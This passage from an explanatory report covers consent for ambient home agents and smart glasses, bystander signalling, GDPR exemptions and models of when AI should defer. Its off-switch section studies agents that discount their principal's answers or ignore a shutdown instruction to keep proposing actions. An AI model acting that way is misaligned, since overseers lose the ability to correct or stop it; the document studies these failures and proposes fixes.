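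Participants rated the data collection from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 7 (totally acceptable), then rated it again after reading a sentence that removed one of six facets of consent. Chiang and colleagues also asked participants which of these defects in consent they had experienced themselves.

| Facet | What the extra sentence described | Had experienced something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | The person felt pressured into being around the device | 9% |
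| Revertible | The person could not delete the data | 30% |
| Informed | Nobody had told the person about the data collection | 48% |
| Enthusiastic | The person was not enthusiastic about being around the device | 29% |
| Specific | The person could not specify details such as what the device would record | 42% |
| Unburdensome | The person found it very hard to stop the data collection | 34% |

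The average rating fell from 4.44 to 3.67. Of the individual ratings, 58 per cent stayed the same, 39 per cent fell and 3 per cent rose. Removing any of the six facets lowered the average. Pressure lowered it most, by 1.4 points, and lack of specificity lowered it least, by 0.4.

When Chiang and colleagues asked directly what matters, participants agreed most strongly with statements about being informed. The two results may be compatible, because people who already assume that nobody tells visitors about a smart lock will not change their rating when they read that nobody did, whereas pressure may have surprised them. The size of each drop in ratings therefore partly reflects what participants already assumed, and being informed may matter more than the drop for it suggests.

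The story about the motion sensor produced the largest fall, 1.5 points, although several participants dismissed such sensors as harmless compared with cameras. It is also the story most like a home with an ambient agent. However, it was the only one about a married couple, so the survey can't show whether the marriage or the sensor mattered. A camera beside the bed in a rented flat produced the smallest fall, 0.2 points, because participants had rated it so low to begin with.

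Participants mostly held the device's owner responsible for obtaining consent. Seventy-eight per cent called the owner "very responsible", usually because the owner had chosen to buy the device and decided where to put it. More than 80 per cent said that the person being recorded had no responsibility at all. Participants were divided on manufacturers, with 102 people calling them very responsible and 115 saying they were not responsible.

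These were the opinions of people reading stories about data. Nobody asked them how a guest feels when a room warms up overnight because of someone else's remark. The results do support some practical steps on data. Chiang and colleagues suggest that owners tell visitors about devices before they arrive, when it is easier to object or stay elsewhere. They also suggest that manufacturers delete voices that match no registered user, and that devices let visitors give or refuse consent without going through the owner. This last step would help a cleaner in a large office more than a guest in a flat, because a host with only one guest would know who refused.

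### Would the problem disappear without AI?

The organisers of a workshop asked how consent might evolve in a world without AI-driven personalisation, where services collect only the data they strictly need. In a short position paper, *Do we have a shared understanding of consent?*, Chiang and Cobb (2026) reply that giving up personalisation would probably not limit data collection in this way. They argue that even if it did, the problems with consent would remain, because they come from unequal power and social norms.

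A nanny, for example, would find it as hard to object to an old camera that only stores film as to a new one that analyses it. The argument is convincing about why people can't refuse, but AI still changes what they would be refusing. Few employers would watch 200 hours of film, but an AI system can search it in minutes for every time the nanny looked at her phone.

Chiang and Cobb have also begun interviewing experts on consent, who disagree about what it is for. Some see consent as a way to respect people's autonomy, so nothing can replace asking. Others see it as protection, so an equally effective safeguard could replace it. Processing the guest's voice inside the home and deleting it within a second might satisfy the second group but would not satisfy the first.

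Two of the experts also disagreed about withdrawing consent. One thought people who withdraw should be able to have existing recordings deleted, and the other thought withdrawal only stops new ones. A designer has to choose between these policies before a guest asks. The interviews were still under way, so they don't establish how many experts hold each view.

Helen Hester, a professor of gender, technology and cultural politics, argues in an interview with Shanahan (2026), *Welcome to the tech consent crisis*, that better consent procedures can't do enough for people whose data a system processes even though they never use it. She thinks the public should decide collectively how such devices enter daily life.

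### How a bystander finds out and answers

Wearable devices also create this problem outside the home, where strangers see no set-up screen and have no host to ask. Designers have proposed several ways for a wearer's device and a bystander to communicate.

| Method | What the bystander has to do | What the device does |
|---|---|---|
| Recording light | Notice it, understand it, then move away or object | Shows a light while it records |
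| Spoken notice | Hear it and reply | Announces the recording or prompts the wearer to ask |
| Opt-out signal | Notice the camera, then make a gesture or carry a beacon | Blurs the person's face once it detects the signal |
| Opt-in | Nothing, unless willing to appear | Blurs every face until the person agrees |
| Voice filter | Nothing, unless willing to be recorded | Keeps only the voices of people who have agreed |

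**Recording lights.** *Somebody's Watching Me* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people notice the light beside a laptop's webcam. The researchers gave 98 people ordinary tasks and secretly switched on the webcam for ten seconds. During tasks on the computer, 45 per cent noticed the light, including people who recalled it only when they saw it in a list of possible events. During a paper task in front of the same computer, only 5 per cent noticed it.

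Of the 44 people who reported the light during the computer task, 20 did not report that the webcam had recorded them, so they apparently missed its meaning. In a follow-up experiment, large symbols on the screen raised the proportion who noticed to 93 per cent during the computer task and 59 per cent during the paper task. Glasses have no outward-facing screen to show such symbols, and their light may be across a room or in bright sun. However, people look at faces more than at webcams.

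*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 525 people in China, some as actual or potential wearers of camera glasses and the rest as bystanders. Only 41 per cent of bystanders and 35 per cent of wearers thought the glasses' indicator lights were sufficient. Respondents complained that the lights were small, faint in bright places, easy to cover and meaningless to anyone who had not learned about them. In an earlier diary study with 15 participants, *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024), wearers also considered the indicators ineffective.

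Bystanders who watch for a recording light can wrongly conclude that a camera is off. According to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), the light on its newer glasses comes on when the wearer takes photos or video to keep or stream, but stays off when an AI feature uses the camera, for example to translate a menu. Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every AI request, and says it protects bystanders in other ways, such as removing key identifying information.

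Under this policy, a dark light no longer means that the camera is off, although the worry about habituation is reasonable. Kimery (2026) makes the same objection in *Meta's smart glasses privacy defense falters*. A second colour for AI use would preserve the distinction. Wang and colleagues showed people a ring of lights that worked this way. Glasses users rated it well, but specialists in human-computer interaction were more sceptical.

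People can hear a spoken notice while looking elsewhere, and 72 per cent of bystanders in Wang and colleagues' study wanted sound alerts. Verbal notice from the wearer was more popular with wearers (60 per cent) than with bystanders (35 per cent). A stranger on a busy street may walk past before the wearer finishes speaking, and one interviewee found it embarrassing for a device to announce itself.

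Telling people about a recording also does not settle what happens if someone refuses. Privacy Mediation Cards, a set of design prompts, includes the question of whether the wearer then becomes responsible for protecting that person. If the device cannot exclude one speaker, the wearer has to stop recording entirely or ignore the refusal. The digital rights group EFF adds that bystanders who notice a stranger recording have to start the conversation themselves, which can turn confrontational.

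**Opt-out signals.** In *BlindSpot*, Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025) built a phone app that lets bystanders signal that they want their faces blurred. When a bystander swipes a hand across their face from left to right, the app blurs the face before storing the video. Swiping the other way removes the blur. The app checks that the hand and face appear to be the same distance away, so that it doesn't mistake someone else's hand for the bystander's. Bystanders can instead carry a small flashing light or a radio tag.

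| Signal | Correct at 3 m, normal light | Correct at 10 m, normal light | Correct at 10 m, bright light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gesture | 90% | Out of range | Out of range | 0.2 seconds |
| Flashing light | 95% | 85% | 65% | 0.6 seconds |
| Radio tag | 95% | 95% | Light has no effect | 2 seconds |

Each figure comes from 20 trials with a person standing still, so a difference of five percentage points is a single trial. At three metres, the gesture system changed a face's setting once in 20 trials when nobody had signalled. If this error removes a blur, the app records someone who has explicitly refused.

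The larger problem is that the camera records everyone by default. People who haven't noticed the glasses won't swipe, and glasses from a manufacturer that doesn't support the gesture won't respond to it. Wang and colleagues interviewed ten glasses users and ten specialists, and none of the users chose gestures for public places. One said that gestures shift the burden to the victim. Chiang and colleagues' participants similarly refused to hold the recorded person responsible.

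An opt-in design protects bystanders by default, so they don't have to ask for privacy. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2026) describes a prototype that blurs faces as it captures them, can substitute artificial faces, and lets the wearer recover the originals only with consent. *See Me If You Can* (2026) reports interviews with 18 wearers and bystanders about a similar design. Bystanders called it essential and wanted even stronger anonymity. Wearers valued the safeguards but found the blurred pictures limiting, and wanted to turn the protection on only where it was relevant. If the wearer decides when it is relevant, bystanders again depend on the wearer's judgement.

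Other systems try to infer who has agreed. BystandAR uses the wearer's gaze and voice to decide whom the wearer is interacting with, and masks everyone else. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou object that a wearer who asks a stranger for directions also looks at and speaks to the stranger. The system would leave the stranger's face visible, although the stranger agreed only to give directions.

When Limitless announced a recording pendant in 2024, it described a "consent mode" that would leave out a new voice until that person agreed aloud, so bystanders would stay out of the recording even if they never noticed the pendant. However, the pendant has to analyse a voice to recognise that it is new. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, so this analysis may itself need consent.

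A filter can also confuse two similar voices or fail when people talk at once. One that wrongly keeps 2 per cent of a guest's sentences would save ten sentences from a guest who speaks 500 over dinner. Even if the filter removes everything the guest says, the wearer's own words can reveal what they discussed. For example, a recording of the wearer saying "I'm so sorry about the divorce" still reveals the divorce.

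### Smart glasses and wearable recorders in late 2026

By the end of 2026, large companies were selling devices that can record throughout the day. Hindustan Times' *Your Apple Watch Can Listen In on Conversations* (2026) describes wearing an Apple Watch or Amazon's Bee bracelet, either of which can capture all the wearer's conversations. Cox tested the watch for *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (2026) and found that it also captured conversations Cox took no part in. Limitless, which became part of Meta in December 2025, no longer sells its pendant to new customers.

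The main dispute over smart glasses has been about secret filming. University of Sydney researchers analysed hundreds of social media videos and described men using glasses to record women covertly and post the footage (*Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests*, 2026). In July, New York banned smart glasses from all 1,240 of its courts, according to Constantin's *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (2026). At the time, Meta was making its recording light harder to bypass, while also testing glasses whose sensors stay on. In August, Bell's *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record* (2026) reported another fix, for a method of filming with the light covered.

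*EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain want a common EU position on smart glasses, partly because of gaps in the protection of bystanders. But member states also support changes to data protection law that could make it easier to train AI on recordings from the glasses. The changes would recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal ground for training and remove an unconditional right to object.

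Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, opposes rules specific to smart glasses and would instead use existing laws against misuse and have the United States pass a general federal privacy law. That approach suits harassment and voyeurism, which are wrong whatever the camera. It does less to protect a dinner guest whose harmless remarks end up in a host's searchable archive, because there may be no misuse for a court to punish.

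### Accidental activation

A voice assistant is supposed to record only after it detects its wake word, such as "Alexa". Sometimes it mistakes another sound for the word and records people who didn't mean to talk to it. Even the owner hasn't agreed to that recording, because the owner's permission covered only requests, and guests may not have agreed to any recording.

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois et al., 2020) measured how often smart speakers activate by mistake. The researchers played 134 hours of television programmes, twice, to popular speakers in the United States and Britain. The speakers activated falsely up to 0.95 times an hour. At that rate, a home with four hours of talk or television a day would have nearly 1,400 false activations a year. Most activations were short, but on some devices a tenth lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to capture a name and a diagnosis.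 Television dialogue differs from family conversation, and speakers have changed since 2020, so the current rate in homes may differ.

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy found more than 1,000 sound sequences that could wake an assistant by mistake. Alexa responded to "unacceptable" and "election", and Google's assistant to "OK, cool".

Apple and Google have settled class actions over such recordings in federal courts in California. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in *Lopez v. Apple*, in a settlement filed on 31 December 2024. Claimants could receive up to $20 for each of up to five devices, and had to swear that Siri had activated by accident during a private conversation. Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over what it calls "false accepts". Both companies denied wrongdoing, so the settlements didn't establish that the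 recordings were unlawful.

The Apple settlement covered only people who owned or had bought a Siri device. A guest whose private conversation set off the host's speaker could not claim for that recording, although the guest had agreed to even less than the host. Google's settlement covered both buyers and people recorded when a device activated by mistake.

An ambient agent that responds to muttered requests has no wake word, which makes its mistaken activations harder to count. When a smart speaker wakes to "election", anyone can check the recording and confirm that nobody said "Alexa". An agent without a wake word has to process every remark to find out whether it is a request, so it uses a guest's voice without consent even when it works as intended. Instead of counting mistaken activations, a manufacturer could measure how many seconds of speech the agent stores from people who never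 consented. Deleting speech on the device as soon as the agent rules out a request would lower that number, though not to zero.

### The household exemption

European data law often doesn't help a guest against a host. Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts what an individual does with personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". This spares people who keep an address book or film a birthday party from the legal duties of a company, but it also means that a host who keeps a recording of a guest purely for household use probably doesn't need the guest's consent under the GDPR. Other laws may still apply. German criminal law, for example, prohibits secretly recording someone's private speech.

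The exemption has several limits:

- **Companies.** Recital 18 explains that the GDPR still applies to businesses that provide the means for household processing. If the agent's manufacturer stores the guest's voice or uses it to improve a product, the manufacturer needs a legal ground of its own, and the host's tap on "allow" can't supply the guest's consent.
- **Publication.** In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a Swedish church volunteer who put details about colleagues on a public website had gone beyond household activity.
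- **Public space.** In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man had mounted a camera on his house after attacks on his family and home. It also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, so the court held that its use was not "purely" personal.

The reasoning in *Ryneš* probably also applies to someone who wears recording glasses in the street, though that case concerned a fixed camera. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a county court in Oxford ruled against a man whose security devices could pick up his neighbour's conversations well beyond his own property. The judge was especially critical of the audio capture.

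Domestic workers are a harder case. A family that records its cleaner at home is also her employer, and checking on an employee is not clearly a "purely" household activity. Even where the GDPR applies, her consent would be doubtful if she could lose her job for refusing. None of these rules covers temperature, so data law does not help a guest whose room becomes too warm.

### When people in one room want different things

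Suppose everyone in the home has had a say, and they disagree. The resident wants the bedroom at 20 degrees, a guest in the next room wants 18, and the parents have set a maximum of 19 for the baby's room. All three rooms are now at 15 degrees, and a single heating circuit warms them to about the same temperature. The baby's maximum is a safety limit, so the agent applies it before any rule for settling differences in preference.

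| Rule | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Owner priority | Heats to 19, the closest it can get to the resident's 20 |
| Most restrictive wish | Heats to 18, if "restrictive" means the lowest temperature |
| Turn-taking | Heats to 19 on the resident's nights and 18 on the guest's |
| Separate rules for each space | Needs a valve on each radiator; then 20 in the bedroom, 18 for the guest and at most 19 for the baby |

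Owner priority is simple, and it gives control to the person most participants in Chiang and colleagues' study held responsible. But it gives a controlling partner everything they ask for. It can also be unclear who the owner is, since one person may have bought the agent, another may pay for the heating, and a landlord may own the boiler.

Following the most restrictive wish works better for recording than for heating. With a microphone, the restrictive choice is to record nothing unless everybody agrees, which usually means losing some convenience. Heating has no equivalent neutral choice. If the agent picks the lowest temperature anyone requests, whoever likes the cold always gets their way, which could harm an elderly relative. If "restrictive" means changing as little as possible, a house at 15 degrees stays there even if that suits nobody.

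Taking turns is fair to people who live together for months, but a guest who stays one night may never get a turn. It also makes little sense for recording, because a day without recording doesn't make up for being recorded the next day.

Separate rules for private and shared spaces come closest to how people already think. A quarter of Chiang and colleagues' participants distinguished between private and public areas when explaining their ratings. Most of Wang and colleagues' interviewees favoured a simple light in public, but 60 to 70 per cent chose automatic blocking for sensitive spaces such as changing rooms. These preferences concern cameras, and walls block a camera's view better than they block heat or sound.

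Few studies have directly compared these rules in real homes. The closest evidence comes from Zeng and Roesner, who in 2019 gave seven households an app with several kinds of control to use for a month. One feature limited devices to people nearby, and another let some members supervise others' use. The households rarely used the restrictions, largely because members trusted each other and already had ways of settling disagreements. Each household had volunteered together and got on reasonably well, so the result is weak evidence about homes where one person fears another.

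For the home at 11 pm, a combination of rules seems better than any single one. The agent would never exceed the maximum temperature for the baby, regardless of anyone's preference, and would record in shared rooms only if everyone there had agreed. If the heating can be controlled room by room, the person using a private room would choose its temperature. If the whole home is on a single circuit, the resident and the guest could agree on a temperature over dinner, which is easier than having the agent infer one from a muttered remark.

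## Deferring to people, limiting actions and undoing them

A household can agree on some heating decisions in advance, but it can't foresee every case. For the rest, an agent can defer, which means leaving the decision to a person or postponing it. A simple model from AI safety research shows when an agent gains by letting a person decide. The gain disappears if the person is careless or asleep, so an agent in a home also needs a sensible fallback for when nobody can decide.

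### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked why a machine would ever let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Their model has a robot, a person and one possible action, worth U to the person. The person knows U. The robot can only estimate it, but its sole aim is to do what is best for the person. It has three options:

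- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, after which the person either approves it (U) or switches the robot off (0).

A rational person approves the action only if U is not negative, so proposing is never worse than the other two options. If the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, proposing is strictly better. Its advantage over the next best option is the smaller of two amounts:

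min [P(U > 0) × average benefit, P(U < 0) × average harm]

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect judge allows the action only when its value is positive, so proposing it is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The formula gives the same advantage, since the smaller of 6 and 8 is 6.

The result depends on the person being a good judge, on asking having no downside, and on somebody being there to answer. The table shows the same action with these assumptions relaxed.

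| Who judges the proposal | Value of proposing |
|---|---|
| Someone who is always right | 6 |
| Someone who is always right, if the question costs 2 | 4 |
| Someone who approves every good proposal and 80 per cent of bad ones | −0.4 |
| The same careless person, if the question costs 2 | −2.4 |
| Nobody, and the agent treats silence as refusal | 0 |
| Nobody, and the agent treats silence as approval | −2 |

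With the careless judge, the agent should switch off rather than ask. The two options are equally good when a person approves 75 per cent of bad proposals, and more than 75 per cent of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. When nobody is there to answer, proposing only delays switching off or acting, depending on whether the agent treats silence as refusal or consent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a case where deferring would be wrong. A car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it ought to do and the child's answer would say little about whether it was right. For a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution, they show that the incentive to defer is

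σ² × s − |μ| × c

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the estimate, s is how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with U, on average, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. An uncertain robot with a discerning supervisor should defer. A confident robot whose supervisor answers almost at random should not.

Approval in this game matters only as evidence about what the person wants. If the same action had a 0.8 probability of being good, acting would have an expected value of 4, and the robot would go ahead when nobody was there to ask. As with Horvitz's rule, the need for permission has to be added as a separate limit.

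### Answers that the agent discounts

An agent may also have reason to doubt the answer it receives. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant, Rob, that might book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5, because Alice would refuse in the one case in ten where she dislikes the hotel. But if her answer has more than about a 1.2 per cent chance of being wrong, because Rob mishears it or she doesn't say what she means, booking without asking has the higher expected value.

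Rob could also listen to Alice and then decide for itself. Listening can't make its decision worse, but with an error rate of 2 per cent Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth concludes that an agent can value information about people's preferences and still not defer to them. Gesture detectors could easily have that error rate, so a very confident heating agent might treat each shake of the head as a detection error.

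An agent can reasonably ignore unreliable answers if its own estimate is good. But Neth points out that the game was attractive because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly, and now they have to specify the agent's initial beliefs correctly instead. If the agent is wrongly convinced that the resident likes 23 degrees, it will be hardest to correct, even though this is when it most needs correcting.

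According to *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety researcher Ryan Carey argued for systems that obey a shutdown command even if the agent's beliefs are wrong, as long as, for example, one small verified module works. In a home, that module could be a button that cuts the agent's connection to the boiler, which would work whatever the agent thought of the resident's judgement.

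Repeated proposals cause another difficulty. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, by Freedman and Gleave (2022), examines CIRL, the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In these models, a machine learns a person's goals while serving them. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot can do A, worth −1, or B, worth +1. It proposes A, and the person tells it to switch off. In a single round it would obey, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on and propose B, so it ignores the instruction. Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the robot off, so a person who still chooses "off" must want the robot off.

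Based on their study of software practitioners, Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. The bedside clock could do this with two buttons, "Not the heating" and "Nothing tonight". If it had only a "No" button, an agent whose offer of heating was refused could offer to close the window, and then offer something else.

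### When the agent knows more than the person

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files from someone's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

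| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Run the code?", a person with version 1.0 should refuse and one with version 2.0 should approve, which gives an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So always deferring isn't the best policy, even when the person is perfectly rational and asking has no penalty.

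A fuller question removes the problem. If the assistant asks "This code is for version 2.0. Run it?", the person can decide correctly every time, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone. Giving the person only somewhat more information is less dependable, and can make the best policy defer less often.

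*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects an average gain of 49 and would approve. The robot predicts that she would approve and that asking would only reduce the payoff by 100, so it goes ahead without asking and brings down the stack. If she understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she would take the question as a warning and stop the retrieval.

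If a home agent asks "Heat the bedroom?" every night, the same question won't work as a warning. When the agent has information that should change the user's answer, the prompt has to include that information, as in "The baby's room is already at 21°. Heat anyway?"

### Learning which decisions to pass on

The off-switch game treats a person's judgement as a given. Learning to defer is a way of training a system to estimate where a person's judgement is better than its own. Earlier methods let a model pass on difficult cases for a fixed penalty, whoever received them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the penalty with the person's own error:

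total loss = model's errors on cases it keeps + person's errors on cases it passes on

A model that has low confidence in identifying a rare form of skin cancer should still make the diagnosis, rather than deferring to the doctor, if the doctor is even worse at recognising it.

Madras and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants, predicting who would reoffend. A second model stood in for the human decision-maker and had information the first model lacked. In one test, the researchers reversed 30 per cent of the second model's predictions for younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. The trained system learned to refer more older defendants and fewer younger ones to the second model, and the best combinations were more accurate than either model alone.

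Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the ideal rule for when all errors are equally bad. The system should hand a case to a person if that person is at least as likely to be right as the system's own best answer. If the system is 70 per cent sure, it should defer to someone who gets such cases right 90 per cent of the time, but not to someone who gets 60 per cent right.

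To train a system to do this, they add "pass" to its list of possible answers and use the loss

−log P(correct answer) − [person was right] × log P("pass")

where the bracket is 1 if the person answered that training case correctly and 0 otherwise. The system always gains by giving the correct answer a higher probability. It gains from "pass" only on cases that the person got right. Because one model learns both tasks together, it can concentrate its limited capacity on the cases where the person is weak.

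In a test with small photographs of ten kinds of object, the simulated expert was perfect on five kinds and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the combined system was 70.1 per cent accurate, compared with 62.3 per cent for a method that trained separate models of the task and the expert and compared their confidence. A second test used real people's labels to simulate an average person, who was 95.2 per cent accurate alone, compared with 96.3 per cent for the combined system. The system classified about half of the images itself, with 99.2 per cent accuracy, and left the rest to the person, which is more questions than a household would tolerate.

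The method needs examples of the person's decisions together with the correct answers. Questions about what a photograph shows have correct answers, but "does the resident want heat?" has hardly any answer apart from what the resident says. A manufacturer could compare the tap at 11 pm with the same person's opinion at breakfast, and count the tap as an error if the two differ. Some household questions do have independent answers, such as whether carbon monoxide is present. A resident can't smell the gas, so an agent with a working detector should not leave that judgment to the resident.

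The system also needs to know whether the person will answer. If it were trained on accuracy alone, it would send questions even to someone who is asleep. Suppose the household has authorised the heating, the agent's guess is right 70 per cent of the time, and the resident's answer is right 95 per cent of the time. If no answer comes, the agent falls back on a default that is right half the time. Asking is then better than guessing only if the resident answers more than about 44 per cent of the time.

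Most deferral rules still come from fixed records of past decisions, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), which instead has a system learn people's abilities as it works, within limits on how much each can handle. Several other recent papers also make the human side more realistic:

- *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a person's accuracy vary with the number of cases already handled, and sets upper and lower limits on that workload.
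- *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets both accuracy and availability change. In its hardest test, an expert can drift from perfect accuracy to guessing.
- *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models cases queuing for review, so that the cost of one more question depends on how many are already waiting.
- *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) counts the cost of the expert answers needed for training, which earlier work mostly treated as free.

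These changes suit a home, where the same person's alertness and availability vary over the day. But the experiments mostly use classification tasks with known answers, and none shows how well such a system would learn one resident's habits from a few answers a week.

### Postponing, smaller steps and safe defaults

When nobody can make a decision, the agent can postpone it until somebody can. This works well for ordering heating oil, where a few hours make no difference, but badly for heating a cold bedroom overnight, because permission at breakfast comes too late. The agent should check the facts again before it acts on a late answer.

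When a system is uncertain, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly, which reduces the need to undo things later. In the heating example, full heating was worth p and waiting was worth 0.9 − 0.6p, where p is the probability that the resident wants heat. Suppose that raising the temperature by one degree for twenty minutes is worth 0.7 if the resident wants heat and 0.75 if not, or 0.75 − 0.05p on average. Waiting is then best when p is below 0.27, the small step is best between 0.27 and 0.71, and full heating is best above that. The middle range is almost the same as the range in which it was best to ask a question that caused little bother. The agent was 59 per cent confident in its reading of the mutter, which makes the small step worth 0.72 and full heating 0.59.

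A small step can therefore make up for much of what the agent loses when it can't ask, provided the household has authorised it. But small steps can add up. Five mutters could produce five extra degrees, so the agent needs a limit on the total. Some actions can't be done in small steps. A door can't be partly locked, and closing the window even halfway makes enough noise to wake the baby.

People seem to like checkpoints in longer tasks. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end.

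A safe default is a state that the household or manufacturer chooses in advance for times when the agent can't decide. It is often "off", but leaving the heating off in a hard frost can burst the pipes, which is why many thermostats have a frost setting that keeps the house a few degrees above freezing. A lock that stays shut in a power cut keeps burglars out, but on the inside of a fire exit it could kill people by trapping them. The designer has to decide which danger matters more for each device, because the agent may have to fall back on the default when its sensors or reasoning have failed.

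### What undo is worth

The ability to undo an action makes a wrong guess less harmful. In the heating example, unwanted heating was worth 0. If an easy undo raises that to 0.6, the expected value of acting becomes

p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.4p

This equals the value of waiting, 0.9 − 0.6p, when p is 0.30. The threshold for acting has therefore fallen from about 0.56 to 0.30, so the agent should now turn up the heating on many nights when it would previously have left it alone. At p = 0.4, for example, acting is worth 0.76 and waiting is worth 0.66.

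The agent will also be wrong more often. Suppose that its probabilities are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over 100 nights, lowering the threshold from 0.56 to 0.30 reduces the nights when it fails to provide wanted heat from about 16 to between 4 and 5, but raises the nights of unwanted heating from about 10 to about 25. If undo works as promised, it reduces the harm from each night of unwanted heating from 0.9 to 0.3, so the total harm from unwanted heating falls slightly. But if undo really reduces the harm by only 0.2, to 0.7 per night, that total roughly doubles compared with having no undo and the old threshold.

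That could easily happen, because somebody has to notice an action before undoing it. Suppose unwanted heating is worth 0.8 if the resident notices and reverses it promptly, and 0 otherwise. The value of 0.6 is then correct only if the resident notices three times in four. A sleeping resident may notice one time in four, which gives a value of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.50. An agent that used the daytime figure at night would act far too readily. A guest may notice immediately but be unable to reverse the heating because they have no access to the controls.

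Undo also restores less than the word suggests:

| Action | What undoing it restores | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Heating the bedroom | The temperature, after a while | Lost sleep and the fuel |
| Closing the window | The open window | The baby's sleep |
| Unlocking the front door | The lock | Anything taken while it was open |
| Sending a recording to a company | Perhaps the company's copy | The secrecy of what people have heard |

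Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make it clearer whether people can reverse an action. A label would be more helpful if it included how long the undo is available and what effects remain afterward, since the word "reversible" alone would omit most of the information in the table's last column.

A timer is more dependable than an undo button. If the heating returns to its earlier setting after twenty minutes unless someone extends the change, nobody has to wake up to reverse it. The timer also leaves the work to whoever wants the change to continue, rather than to the person who never wanted it.

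For the same reason, the ability to undo an action can't replace consent. A household has good reason to grant permission more freely when actions are reversible, but it has to make that decision itself.

### Emergencies

Doing nothing is sometimes the worst choice. If an elderly resident falls in the bathroom and can't get up, an agent that waits for permission to act may leave them there all night.

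Suppose that missing a fall is 200 times as bad as making a needless emergency call. The resident's watch should then call an ambulance whenever the chance of a real fall is above 1/(1 + 200), or about half of one per cent. If the watch mistakes some other movement for a fall once a week, and serious falls happen once in two years, each alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. The watch should therefore call every time, which would mean 52 needless calls a year. This calculation leaves out other patients, who may need those ambulances.

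Asking loudly solves most of this problem. It would ordinarily be too disruptive, but the disruption hardly matters when someone may have fallen. If the wearer stays still for about a minute after a hard fall, the Apple Watch sounds an alarm and counts down 30 seconds before it calls for help. Suppose the wearer cancels 100 of the 104 false alarms in two years. The watch then makes five calls, one of them for a real emergency, so silence raises the probability of an emergency from about 1 per cent to 20 per cent. Silence after a loud alarm is therefore fairly good evidence that the person can't answer, whereas silence after the offer of heating was only weak evidence of agreement.

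An unconscious person has not consented to rescue, so the better justification is that the danger is serious, help can't wait, and nobody who could decide is able to. European data protection law takes this approach in Article 6(1)(d) of the GDPR, which allows the use of personal data when it is necessary to protect someone's vital interests, as a separate ground from consent. Under this justification, the agent may tell an ambulance crew where the person is, but it has no reason to send them a month of recordings. Once the person can answer, the decision returns to them.

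A refusal is harder to handle. If a competent adult gets up and says "don't call anyone", the agent should normally obey, even if it thinks a call would be wise. The case for overriding a refusal is much stronger with carbon monoxide, because the gas can confuse the person refusing and endangers everyone else in the home. One resident can't refuse on behalf of the baby and the guest, so the alarm should keep sounding.

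An agent that acts quickly in an emergency can make it worse. For example, an agent that detects a gas leak might switch on an extractor fan, but a spark from an electrical switch can ignite the gas. Closing a suitable gas valve and warning everyone to leave would be safer. Engineers need to plan safe responses beforehand, because an agent that improvises within seconds may choose the fan.

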